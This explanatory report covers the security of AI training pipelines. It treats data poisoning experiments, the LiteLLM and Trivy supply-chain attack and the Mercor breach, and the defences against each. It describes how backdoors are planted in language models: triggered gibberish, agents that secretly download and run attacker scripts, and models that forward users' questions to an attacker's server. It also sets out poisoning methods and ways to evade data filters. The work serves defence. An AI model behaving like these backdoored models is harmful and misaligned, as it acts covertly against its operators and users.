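# Securing the systems that train AI models: attacks, defences, guidance and law

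## How a model is trained and where attackers can get in

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large file of numbers called weights, which determine what text the model produces when it receives other text. A cluster of computers calculates the weights over weeks from trillions of words of example text. The data, software, machines and people involved make up the training pipeline. Long before customers use the model, an attacker who controls one part of this pipeline may be able to copy the model, change what it learns or stop the training.

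Companies that sell the most capable models publish little about how they make them. Research institutes publish more, and one of the fullest accounts comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of models that they released with the data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has 32 billion weights, which is small for 2026, but it went through the usual stages of training.

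### From web pages to weights

Training starts with collecting data. Most of the text for Olmo 3 came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took 104 of its snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents, collected another 238 million PDF files with its own crawler, and added existing collections of program code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore add text at this stage. Developers have even less control over images. In *Apertus 1.5*, an account of a Swiss public model for text, images and sound, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses. The developer gets whatever is at each address on the day of the download.

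Cleaning comes next. The program Resiliparse extracted the readable text from each page. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, very short and very long documents, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Duplodocus, the institute's own tool for removing duplicates, reduced these to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted the remaining documents by topic and scored them for quality. Two Gemma language models checked the PDFs for personal data, after human annotators had helped decide which kinds of document count as private. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a Chinese commercial model, describes similar work on a cluster that runs Spark and Ray, two open-source programs for spreading a job over many machines.

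Developers also delete text that would give away the answers to their tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping any document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item, where a token is a word or part of a word. All these filters look for junk, repetition or leaked answers, so a planted page that is fluent, original and on topic can pass through them.

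In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of the cleaned text, and after each batch the software adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 went through 5.5 trillion tokens this way, for about nine and a half days on 512 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many multiplications at once) and a further 35 days on 1,024. Two short phases on selected data and long documents brought the whole stage to about 47 days. The training code, OLMo-core, is built on PyTorch, an open-source library that much of the field uses. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state, so that the run can resume after a crash.

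At this point a model can continue text but does not answer questions well. Fine-tuning, which took about nine days, changes that in three passes. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises on problems whose solutions a program can check. The last pass, reinforcement learning, needs the most machinery because a cluster has to generate answers, grade them and update the weights at the same time. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of Nvidia's open models, a single Ray cluster holds the training processes, the copies of the model that write answers and the models that judge them, while a scheduler called SLURM assigns the machines. An intruder who controlled Ray there would be well placed to reach all of these processes. Coding exercises add another risk, because grading them means running programs that a model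 has just written. Xu and colleagues run those programs on a cluster of ordinary processors, separate from the training machines.

Between stages, the Allen Institute evaluated candidate checkpoints and chose which to carry into the next stage. The process took 56 days from the start of training to the last evaluation, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

After training, the model is stored as a file, and the file's size affects how easy it is to steal. A full checkpoint of the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, takes up about 1.2 terabytes. Some 90% of that is optimizer state, which is useful only for resuming the training run. Without it, the checkpoint is 132 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

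The team that trains a model can be very small. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the same four people under all five training tasks, from choosing the architecture to "emergency debugging" during the run, and two of them also worked on preparing the data. One stolen login in a team like that could give an attacker access to the code, the machines and the data at once. Outsiders can have access too. The Apertus project relied on engineers from the Swiss national supercomputing centre, who tuned the network and upgraded the operating system while the project was under way.

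### The four zones of an AI data centre

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, drew a map of the places where this work happens. Their draft, numbered SP 800-239, comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is voluntary guidance. It divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone holds the accelerators, meaning GPUs and similar chips, and the fast network between them.
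- The storage zone holds raw data, prepared data and models. Cheap object storage takes the bulk, and faster systems hold what the accelerators are reading.
- The access zone handles traffic with the outside: logins, data transfer nodes for bulk files, and a gateway for customers' requests to finished models.
- The management zone contains the job schedulers, user identities, monitoring and logs.

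A training run uses all four zones. Web text enters through a data transfer node in the access zone and goes into storage. Cleaning, pretraining and fine-tuning take place in the computing zone, which reads from storage and writes checkpoints back to it. Evaluation belongs in the computing zone too, because testing a model means running it. The scheduler that starts each job is in the management zone, and engineers reach it by logging in through the access zone. The finished weights stay in storage until somebody publishes them or puts the model behind the gateway.

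The map does not cover the building, its power and cooling, its suppliers or its staff, which it leaves to a parallel effort. Some of the easiest ways for an attacker to get in start with a supplier or an employee.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

Attackers on a training pipeline have three aims: theft, tampering and disruption. Theft means taking the model's weights or the associated data, code and passwords. Tampering means altering data, code or weights so that the model differs from what its makers intended. Disruption means slowing or stopping the training run.

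In December 2022, attackers stole data from developers who installed PyTorch's nightly test builds. These builds relied on a component called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package index. The attackers uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that the standard installer preferred PyPI when both sources had the package, so developers who asked for the real component got the fake one. The fake package sent the attackers usernames, network addresses, environment variables and files from the victims' home directories.

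This case illustrates several common computer security terms. The installer's preference was a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that an attacker can use. The fake package was the exploit, the code or technique that uses a flaw. Environment variables often hold credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or program into a system, so a few stolen lines of text can give an attacker access to a whole cluster. This was a supply-chain attack because the victims received the code through a supplier they trusted.

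Many vulnerabilities get a numbered entry, called a CVE (for "common vulnerabilities and exposures"), in a public catalogue. For instance, CVE-2023-29374 is a flaw that could let attackers run their own code through LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A mitigation is anything that limits the harm from a flaw, including a patch.

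As an example of tampering, Smith and Ingram describe a 2017 experiment in which researchers added altered pictures to the training data of a model that reads road signs. The model then mistook a stop sign with a small yellow square on it for a speed limit sign. Behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears is a backdoor, and planting or altering training data to produce it is data poisoning.

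An attacker can disrupt training without touching the model, for example by attacking a data centre's power or cooling, as Guo and Tomlinson note. The Apertus project had a disruption that no attacker caused. While its machines were downloading images, they contacted some addresses on security blacklists, which set off the supercomputing centre's alarms. Repeated retries then led internet providers to blacklist an outgoing address that other scientific projects shared. The team stopped collecting until it had built a proxy, a checkpoint for web traffic, that checks every download against several lists of dangerous addresses. In its first production run, the proxy blocked fewer than 0.01% of the files. An attacker might have caused the same stoppage on purpose by planting such addresses in a public image list.

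### Why training systems are hard to secure

The usual protections for servers, such as access control and prompt patching, also apply to training clusters but work less well there. One reason is that conventional security watches the boundary between an organisation's network and the outside world. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the enormous data flows in a training cluster are internal, from machine to machine. Where 1.2-terabyte checkpoints are routinely moved, an extra internal copy of 132 gigabytes may not stand out. A thief would still have to get the copy across the boundary, and some high-security centres could cap how fast data may leave.

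The software also changes quickly, and much of it is open source. Guo and Tomlinson judge that developers adopt this code faster than anyone can work out how to secure it. Xu and colleagues trained inside containers (sealed bundles of software), using fixed versions of libraries where they needed them and adding their own modifications. Early on, an update to the surrounding system broke the connections between machines, so the team moved more of the network software into its own containers, where the centre's upgrades would disturb it less. This made the runs steadier, but a security fix from the centre may not reach those components unless the team installs it.

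Accelerators often have more than one user. Apertus shared its supercomputer with unrelated projects, one of which needed the entire machine for about two weeks. When different customers use the same chip in turn, one may be able to read data that the previous one left in memory.

Long training runs also give attackers openings. The longest stage of training the 70-billion-weight Apertus model took 463 hours of running time, split into 65 jobs by failures and scheduling. Each job that resumes a run loads a checkpoint, which an attacker could have altered. At the largest sites, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a deliberate crash could easily pass for an ordinary one. Stopping a run to install a patch is also expensive, which tempts operators to put it off. At the Allen Institute's rate, a day's pause on 1,024 GPUs costs about $49,000.

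The worst difficulty is that nobody can tell by reading a model's billions of weights that some of them are wrong. This is why Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* advises treating a model like a program, where any change may have unpredictable effects. Tests catch a backdoor only if they include its trigger. Accidental faults can also go unnoticed, because some defective chips pass the factory's checks and later return wrong results without any error message.

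Xu and colleagues found that their finished models sometimes name another company as their maker, although a careful check of the fine-tuning data found no other company's identity in it. They suspect the cause is text written by other models, either on the web or in the published reasoning examples they used, but they could not confirm this. This happened by accident in a project that has published every dataset it used, so a behaviour that an attacker hid on purpose should be harder to trace. Google recommends keeping provenance records, which show where data, code and models came from and what was done to them. These records will seldom reveal an attack, but once one is found, the developer can use them to work out which models it reached.

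### Attacks on finished models

Two widely discussed attacks target finished models rather than the training process. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. In a distillation attack, someone sends the model many queries and trains a cheaper model on the answers to imitate it. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) repeats the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek made its V3 model by querying OpenAI's models in this way. Neither attack alters or steals the original model's weights.

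The boundary is weak in places. If a developer trains on users' ratings, users can poison the next version by rating wrong answers highly. A model that reads documents during data cleaning, like the ones that screened the PDFs for Olmo 3, could in principle follow an instruction hidden in a document.

### Six ways into the pipeline

Attackers can attack the pipeline itself through six main routes. Several routes affect more than one step. The aims listed are the most likely ones, since an intruder who came to steal can often tamper as well.

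| Way in | Pipeline step | Zone | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Collection; choice of fine-tuning examples | Access, storage | Tampering |
| Compromised software package | Any step that installs outside code | Computing | Theft |
| Exposed cluster software, such as Ray | Cleaning; reinforcement learning | Computing, management | Theft, disruption |
| Model file that runs code when opened | Fine-tuning or evaluation of a downloaded model | Storage, computing | Theft, tampering |
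| Shared GPUs, cloud hosts and firmware (software built into hardware) | Pretraining; fine-tuning | Computing | Theft, tampering |
| Insiders | Every step, and the stored weights | All four | Theft, tampering, disruption |

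## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

An attacker can poison training data without a break-in, by publishing text or images and waiting for a developer to collect and train on them. The main reason to doubt that this would work on a large language model was that the rest of the training data would dilute the poisoned text. Researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is far more text than most attackers could plant.

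Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute). They found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. About 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried.

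### How the experiment worked

The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of data per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of data quantity from that of model size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

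The poisoned documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary public text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. The team chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to refuse them.

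They had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of each token's probability. If every token in a passage had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Random text has a higher perplexity than fluent text. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

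With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data, or one token in about 620,000. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the same data would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length.

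| Weights | Training tokens (approx.) | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text they are trained on. The pattern also held for other behaviours. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack worked about equally well in runs that had used the same number of poisoned samples. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that carried a trigger. Raising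 the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

### Harder behaviours and later training

A model that writes gibberish on command is a nuisance, but an attacker gains little from it. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The models were also small by current standards. In the pretraining data of the largest Olmo 3 model, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be only one token in every 13 million, and the experiment does not show whether 250 documents would still work at that scale. The team also put the poison directly into the training data, bypassing any filter that might have removed it.

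It is also an open question whether safety training would remove these backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test this on the models trained to produce gibberish, but they ran a small trial on those trained to switch to German, fine-tuning them on questions asked in German and answered in English. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and with Pythia it fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the examples directly countered the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted may not write the right ones.

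Two experiments from late 2026 give less reason to rely on later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. When a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic", the agent was meant to download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then fine-tuned them on clean data in stages modelled on Olmo 3's.

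The backdoor survived every stage. Given 32 attempts at each triggered request, the largest of the finished agents produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of requests, and the smaller two did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. On standard tests after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% and a clean one scored 58.3%, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

However, this experiment used far more poisoned documents than the 2025 study, about 500,000 at a poison rate of 0.1%. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger (a rare string of punctuation marks), the finished agent produced the command on only 1.4% of requests. The finding that a few hundred documents suffice does not yet extend to this kind of behaviour.

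Later training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one, so that the models would sometimes forward a user's question to a server run by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this on at most 0.2% of questions. But the server returned correct answers, which received higher rewards than the models' own attempts, so clean reinforcement learning made forwarding more frequent. Afterwards, the models forwarded 40% to 98% of questions like those in training and 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones.

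The attacker's server could also shape what a model learned. The share of Qwen's answers that mentioned one brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68%, while Claude refused to copy the advertisement. The attack failed when only 2% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. It also needs a training environment that lets the model connect to the internet, so cutting that connection would stop this version of the attack.

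### How planted documents get into a dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do it.

The first attack exploits image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who later downloads the dataset. In each of the ten datasets studied, at least 0.01% of the images could be replaced this way for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. New lists have the same problem. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

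To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They answered each request with an error message, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then tested poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

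The other method is to time malicious edits to Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software copies articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict, usually to within about 30 minutes, when it will copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before then enters the snapshot and stays there even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. About 32% of such corrections take more than an hour. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from these figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles, although limits on rapid editing would lower this in practice. The estimate reached 25% for some smaller languages.

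Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain method and found none. After they warned the dataset keepers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a hash of each image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. The researchers added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool, but three datasets that appeared after their paper came without hashes. The researchers also suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order or hold each snapshot for review before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

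An attacker may not need either method to poison a language model, because so much of the training text comes from general web crawls. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that attackers can use public comment sections to add text to other people's websites on a large scale. They also developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much planted text would survive crawling and later cleaning.

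Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of that survival rate, since about 4% of its crawled documents were left after filtering and removing duplicates. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish about 6,500 pages for 250 to get through, and probably fewer if the pages were fluent and original.

### Defences and what they miss

Most of the available defences appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), US guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

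Recorded hashes defend directly against the expired-domain attack. The agencies ask dataset keepers to publish a hash for every item, and developers to discard anything that no longer matches. This discards a lot of harmless data, because websites resize and recompress images for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would save more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check. A matching hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, so a page that was already malicious then will still match. A fresh crawl of the web has no trusted earlier version to compare with.

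For broader protection, the agencies recommend recording the data's provenance in a cryptographically signed ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision digitally. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. These measures protect data after it arrives, including from an employee who tries to alter it unnoticed, much as signatures on finished models protect the weights. But a page may be poisoned even if the ledger correctly records which website it came from and when. The same applies to fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate or rob.

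Developers can also be more selective about sources. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible, and accepting a captioned image from a web crawl only if the same image and caption appear together on many different sites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude original material published on only one. A site's good reputation offers limited protection, because strangers can edit Wikipedia and post in the comment sections of other reputable sites.

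Filtering by content has to be almost perfect when so few documents can poison a model. If a filter catches 99% of planted pages, an attacker who publishes 25,000 still gets 250 through. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoning can survive defences that inspect the data. The defences tested included filters tuned to the specific attack and a judge model given a full description of it. A real defender is unlikely to know that much about an attack.

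Deduplication helps against an attacker who posts the same text thousands of times. It would catch few of the documents in the 250-document experiment, which shared a trigger but had different openings and gibberish. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50 styles, so most of them should not look like copies.

Anomaly detection, which the agencies also recommend, looks for statistically unusual data. It should do well against gibberish, since hundreds of random tokens in a row have a very high perplexity. But the web is full of odd but harmless text, so a strict detector also removes a lot of good data. A careful attacker can also write poison that looks ordinary. Some of the documents that Hu and colleagues planted read like routine notes on software changes and stated in plain prose that a certain file path should trigger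 a certain command. These documents were harder to spot than sample conversations showing the same behaviour, and they also worked much better, achieving 92.7% compared with 3.2%.

Testing the trained model is the last chance to catch a backdoor before release. Testers seldom know the trigger, and *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that they may have neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to overcome these limits by sampling text from the model, which may have memorised some of the poison, and searching the samples for recurring phrases. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

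That is a strong result for fixed phrases, but other backdoors are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor. Reading transcripts is no more reliable if the reader does not know what to look for. When Lai and colleagues had a language model audit a sample of their training transcripts, it flagged 22, only one of which contained the attack. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the attack.

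Hu and colleagues recommend inspecting an agent's commands before they run, because no check on the data or the model is complete. This can block a malicious download whatever the trigger was, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights and does not help with a planted opinion or a subtle error in an answer.

### What the 2025 guidance asks for

*AI Data Security* lists ten general practices. Besides provenance, hashes and signatures, they include trusted computing infrastructure, data classification with access controls, encryption, certified storage, privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Most of these are ordinary data security measures that protect files an organisation already holds. They would not stop its crawler from collecting a poisoned web page.

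For web data, the agencies advise dataset keepers to download their listed items again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. Developers who use Wikipedia snapshots should use only those that a trusted party has verified. Buyers of datasets or models should consider requiring the supplier to certify formally that it knows of no compromised data in them. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's ability to find poisoned data, and the agencies concede that filtering at web scale is "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data for now.

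The guidance is not binding. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, but only companies that train large models can follow much of its advice on web data.

Later research also casts doubt on some of the agencies' advice. They suggest adding clean data during training so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that larger models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as smaller ones were just as vulnerable when the poisoned examples were spread through it. Training on clean data after the last poisoned example did weaken the backdoors, but developers can't arrange this if they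 don't know where the poisoned examples are.

The agencies also write that slow changes in a model's performance suggest data drift, the gradual change in the inputs it receives after release, while abrupt changes suggest an attack. A backdoor causes neither kind of change, because the model performs normally until somebody uses the trigger.

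## A compromised software package: LiteLLM and the Mercor breach

Developers rely on strangers' code as well as their text. A typical Python project lists the packages it needs, each package lists others, and an installer fetches them all, usually from PyPI. In March 2026, attackers used this chain of dependencies to get from a security tool to LiteLLM, a popular AI package, and from there into Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading AI labs.

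The closest precedent is the fake torchtriton package of December 2022. Its makers registered a name that nobody had claimed on PyPI, so they did not have to steal a password, but they reached only people who installed PyTorch's nightly builds. The LiteLLM attackers published under the project's real name, so the ordinary installation command delivered their code.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run it automatically whenever they build a new version. According to Aqua Security (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own build system in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March. Phoenix Security blames what followed on incomplete replacement of the exposed credentials, which left the attackers with some access.

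On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also tampered with trivy-action, an add-on that runs the scanner inside GitHub's build service. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that 75 of trivy-action's 76 version tags were affected. A tag is a label that the project's owner can move to different code, so a developer who asked for an older version by name could receive the malicious code. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned users that the Trivy images (ready-to-run copies) on Docker Hub, a public software library, were dangerous until the early hours of 23 March.

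LiteLLM, a package maintained by a company of the same name, lets a program call more than 100 language models through a single interface. Its developers used Trivy to scan their releases. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, identify three weaknesses in the build process. The build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy, which only needed to read LiteLLM's code, could therefore also read the token for uploading packages to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got the token this way.

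### The malicious versions

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. They bypassed the official build process, and the source code on GitHub contained no malicious code, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Users who read the public code before installing the package would therefore have found nothing wrong.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. In 1.82.7 the malware was in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway, a server that passes requests on to the models. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python can execute every time it starts, so starting any Python program on a machine with that version could set off the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

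The malware collected environment variables, database passwords, cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give remote access to machines) and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters. It encrypted this data and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM did not own. It could also spread through Kubernetes clusters and download more malware.

A programming mistake in the malware exposed the attack. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the .pth file again and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how an engineer named McMahon traced his computer's freeze to the package he had just installed. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, published his findings on its website. The attackers then flooded the public discussion on GitHub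 with automated comments and used compromised maintainer accounts to close it.

Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, while Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours. The security company Integrity360 dates the discovery of the malware to 11:48 and PyPI's block to 13:38, three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's figure is hard to reconcile with this timeline, because it would mean that PyPI blocked the package at around 11:20, before the people who reported the malware had found it. Two to three hours is more likely. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems. PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00.

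### Why one package reached so many firms

TechInformed reports that LiteLLM has nearly 95 million downloads a month, or about three million a day. That rate comes to about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 375,000 in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions, and one company's build system can account for hundreds of them, so these figures are a poor guide to the number of victims.

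Many victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. Toolkits for building AI agents often include it as a component, and installers normally download the newest version unless restricted to an older one. A developer who installed such a toolkit on the morning of 24 March could have received the malware without installing LiteLLM directly.

The package also tends to run on machines that hold valuable credentials. The gateway stores a company's keys to its accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and other providers in one database. An attacker who breaks into the server can get all of these keys, as a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), points out.

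Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that the security firm CloudSEK estimated the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. The attackers probably went on to enter the systems of only some of the organisations that lost credentials, but few victims have come forward.

Researchers attribute the campaign to TeamPCP, a loose group of criminals. The group puts malware in a programming tool, steals the credentials of programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to publish malicious versions of the tools those programmers maintain. In May 2026 it offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest attack of this kind using its malware, judged by downloads of the compromised packages. The same month, a related wave of attacks hit the official Python package of the French AI company Mistral.

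Australian police arrested two men in August. They face a combined 14 charges, and police allege that both were "principal participants" in the group (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts whose work AI companies use to train and improve their models. Its customers have included OpenAI and Meta. By 1 April, Mercor had confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first victim of the TeamPCP campaign to say so officially.

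On 25 June, Mercor told affected experts in a letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data, including personal information. The letter calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", but that description fits Trivy. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected the sensitive information of "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts. It reported no effect on employees' data. It said there was very little effect on customers' information because many customers have the work done on their own platforms.

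The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have much more, about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Fortune (2026) reported that the samples the group published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that Lapsus$ had some internal material, but not how much. Mercor's June statements do not give a volume of data or mention source code. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that a spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about the claim when it first appeared.

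It is also unclear how Lapsus$ would have got the data, since TeamPCP carried out the attack on LiteLLM. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz think the two groups had recently begun to work together, so TeamPCP may have given Lapsus$ stolen credentials or the data itself.

HR Dive, citing *Wired*, reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor. In June Mercor said that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it over the previous few months. Mercor has an obvious interest in saying this, but if it is true and includes Meta and OpenAI, Meta's pause was short and OpenAI did not drop the company.

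A breach at such a supplier can reveal what an AI lab wants its next model to learn and how the lab judges good answers. Tampering with the data would be worse, because the lab might then fine-tune a model on poisoned examples from a supplier it trusts. Mercor reported that the intruder downloaded data, but the company did not report any changes to the data.

### Malicious code inside the training process

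The malware in both torchtriton and LiteLLM looked for credentials and files. A malicious package could also attack the model directly. *(A)iSpy*, a paper from July 2026, covers malicious extensions to machine-learning runtimes, the software that carries out a model's calculations. Developers add extensions to a runtime for purposes such as running an operation faster on a particular chip.

An extension usually runs in the same process as the model, so it may be able to read or change the weights, the training data and the results of each calculation in memory. Checking the hash of the finished model file would not reveal this, because the developer calculates the hash after any changes made during training, and changing results while the model is running does not alter the file. The developer has to check the extension itself, with the same defences as for any other package.

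### Which defences would have broken the chain

Several defences could have stopped the March attack, and LiteLLM adopted or planned most of them afterwards.

| Defence | Where it would have broken the March chain |
|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | LiteLLM's use of the malicious Trivy; users' installation of the malicious LiteLLM |
| Waiting a week before installing new versions | The same two places |
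| Isolated build machines | Trivy's access to LiteLLM's publishing token |
| Publishing without long-lived tokens | The upload to PyPI with a stolen token |
| Build provenance | Users' installation of the malicious LiteLLM, if their installers checked it |
| Short-lived credentials | The attackers' return to Trivy; their later use of credentials from LiteLLM and Mercor |

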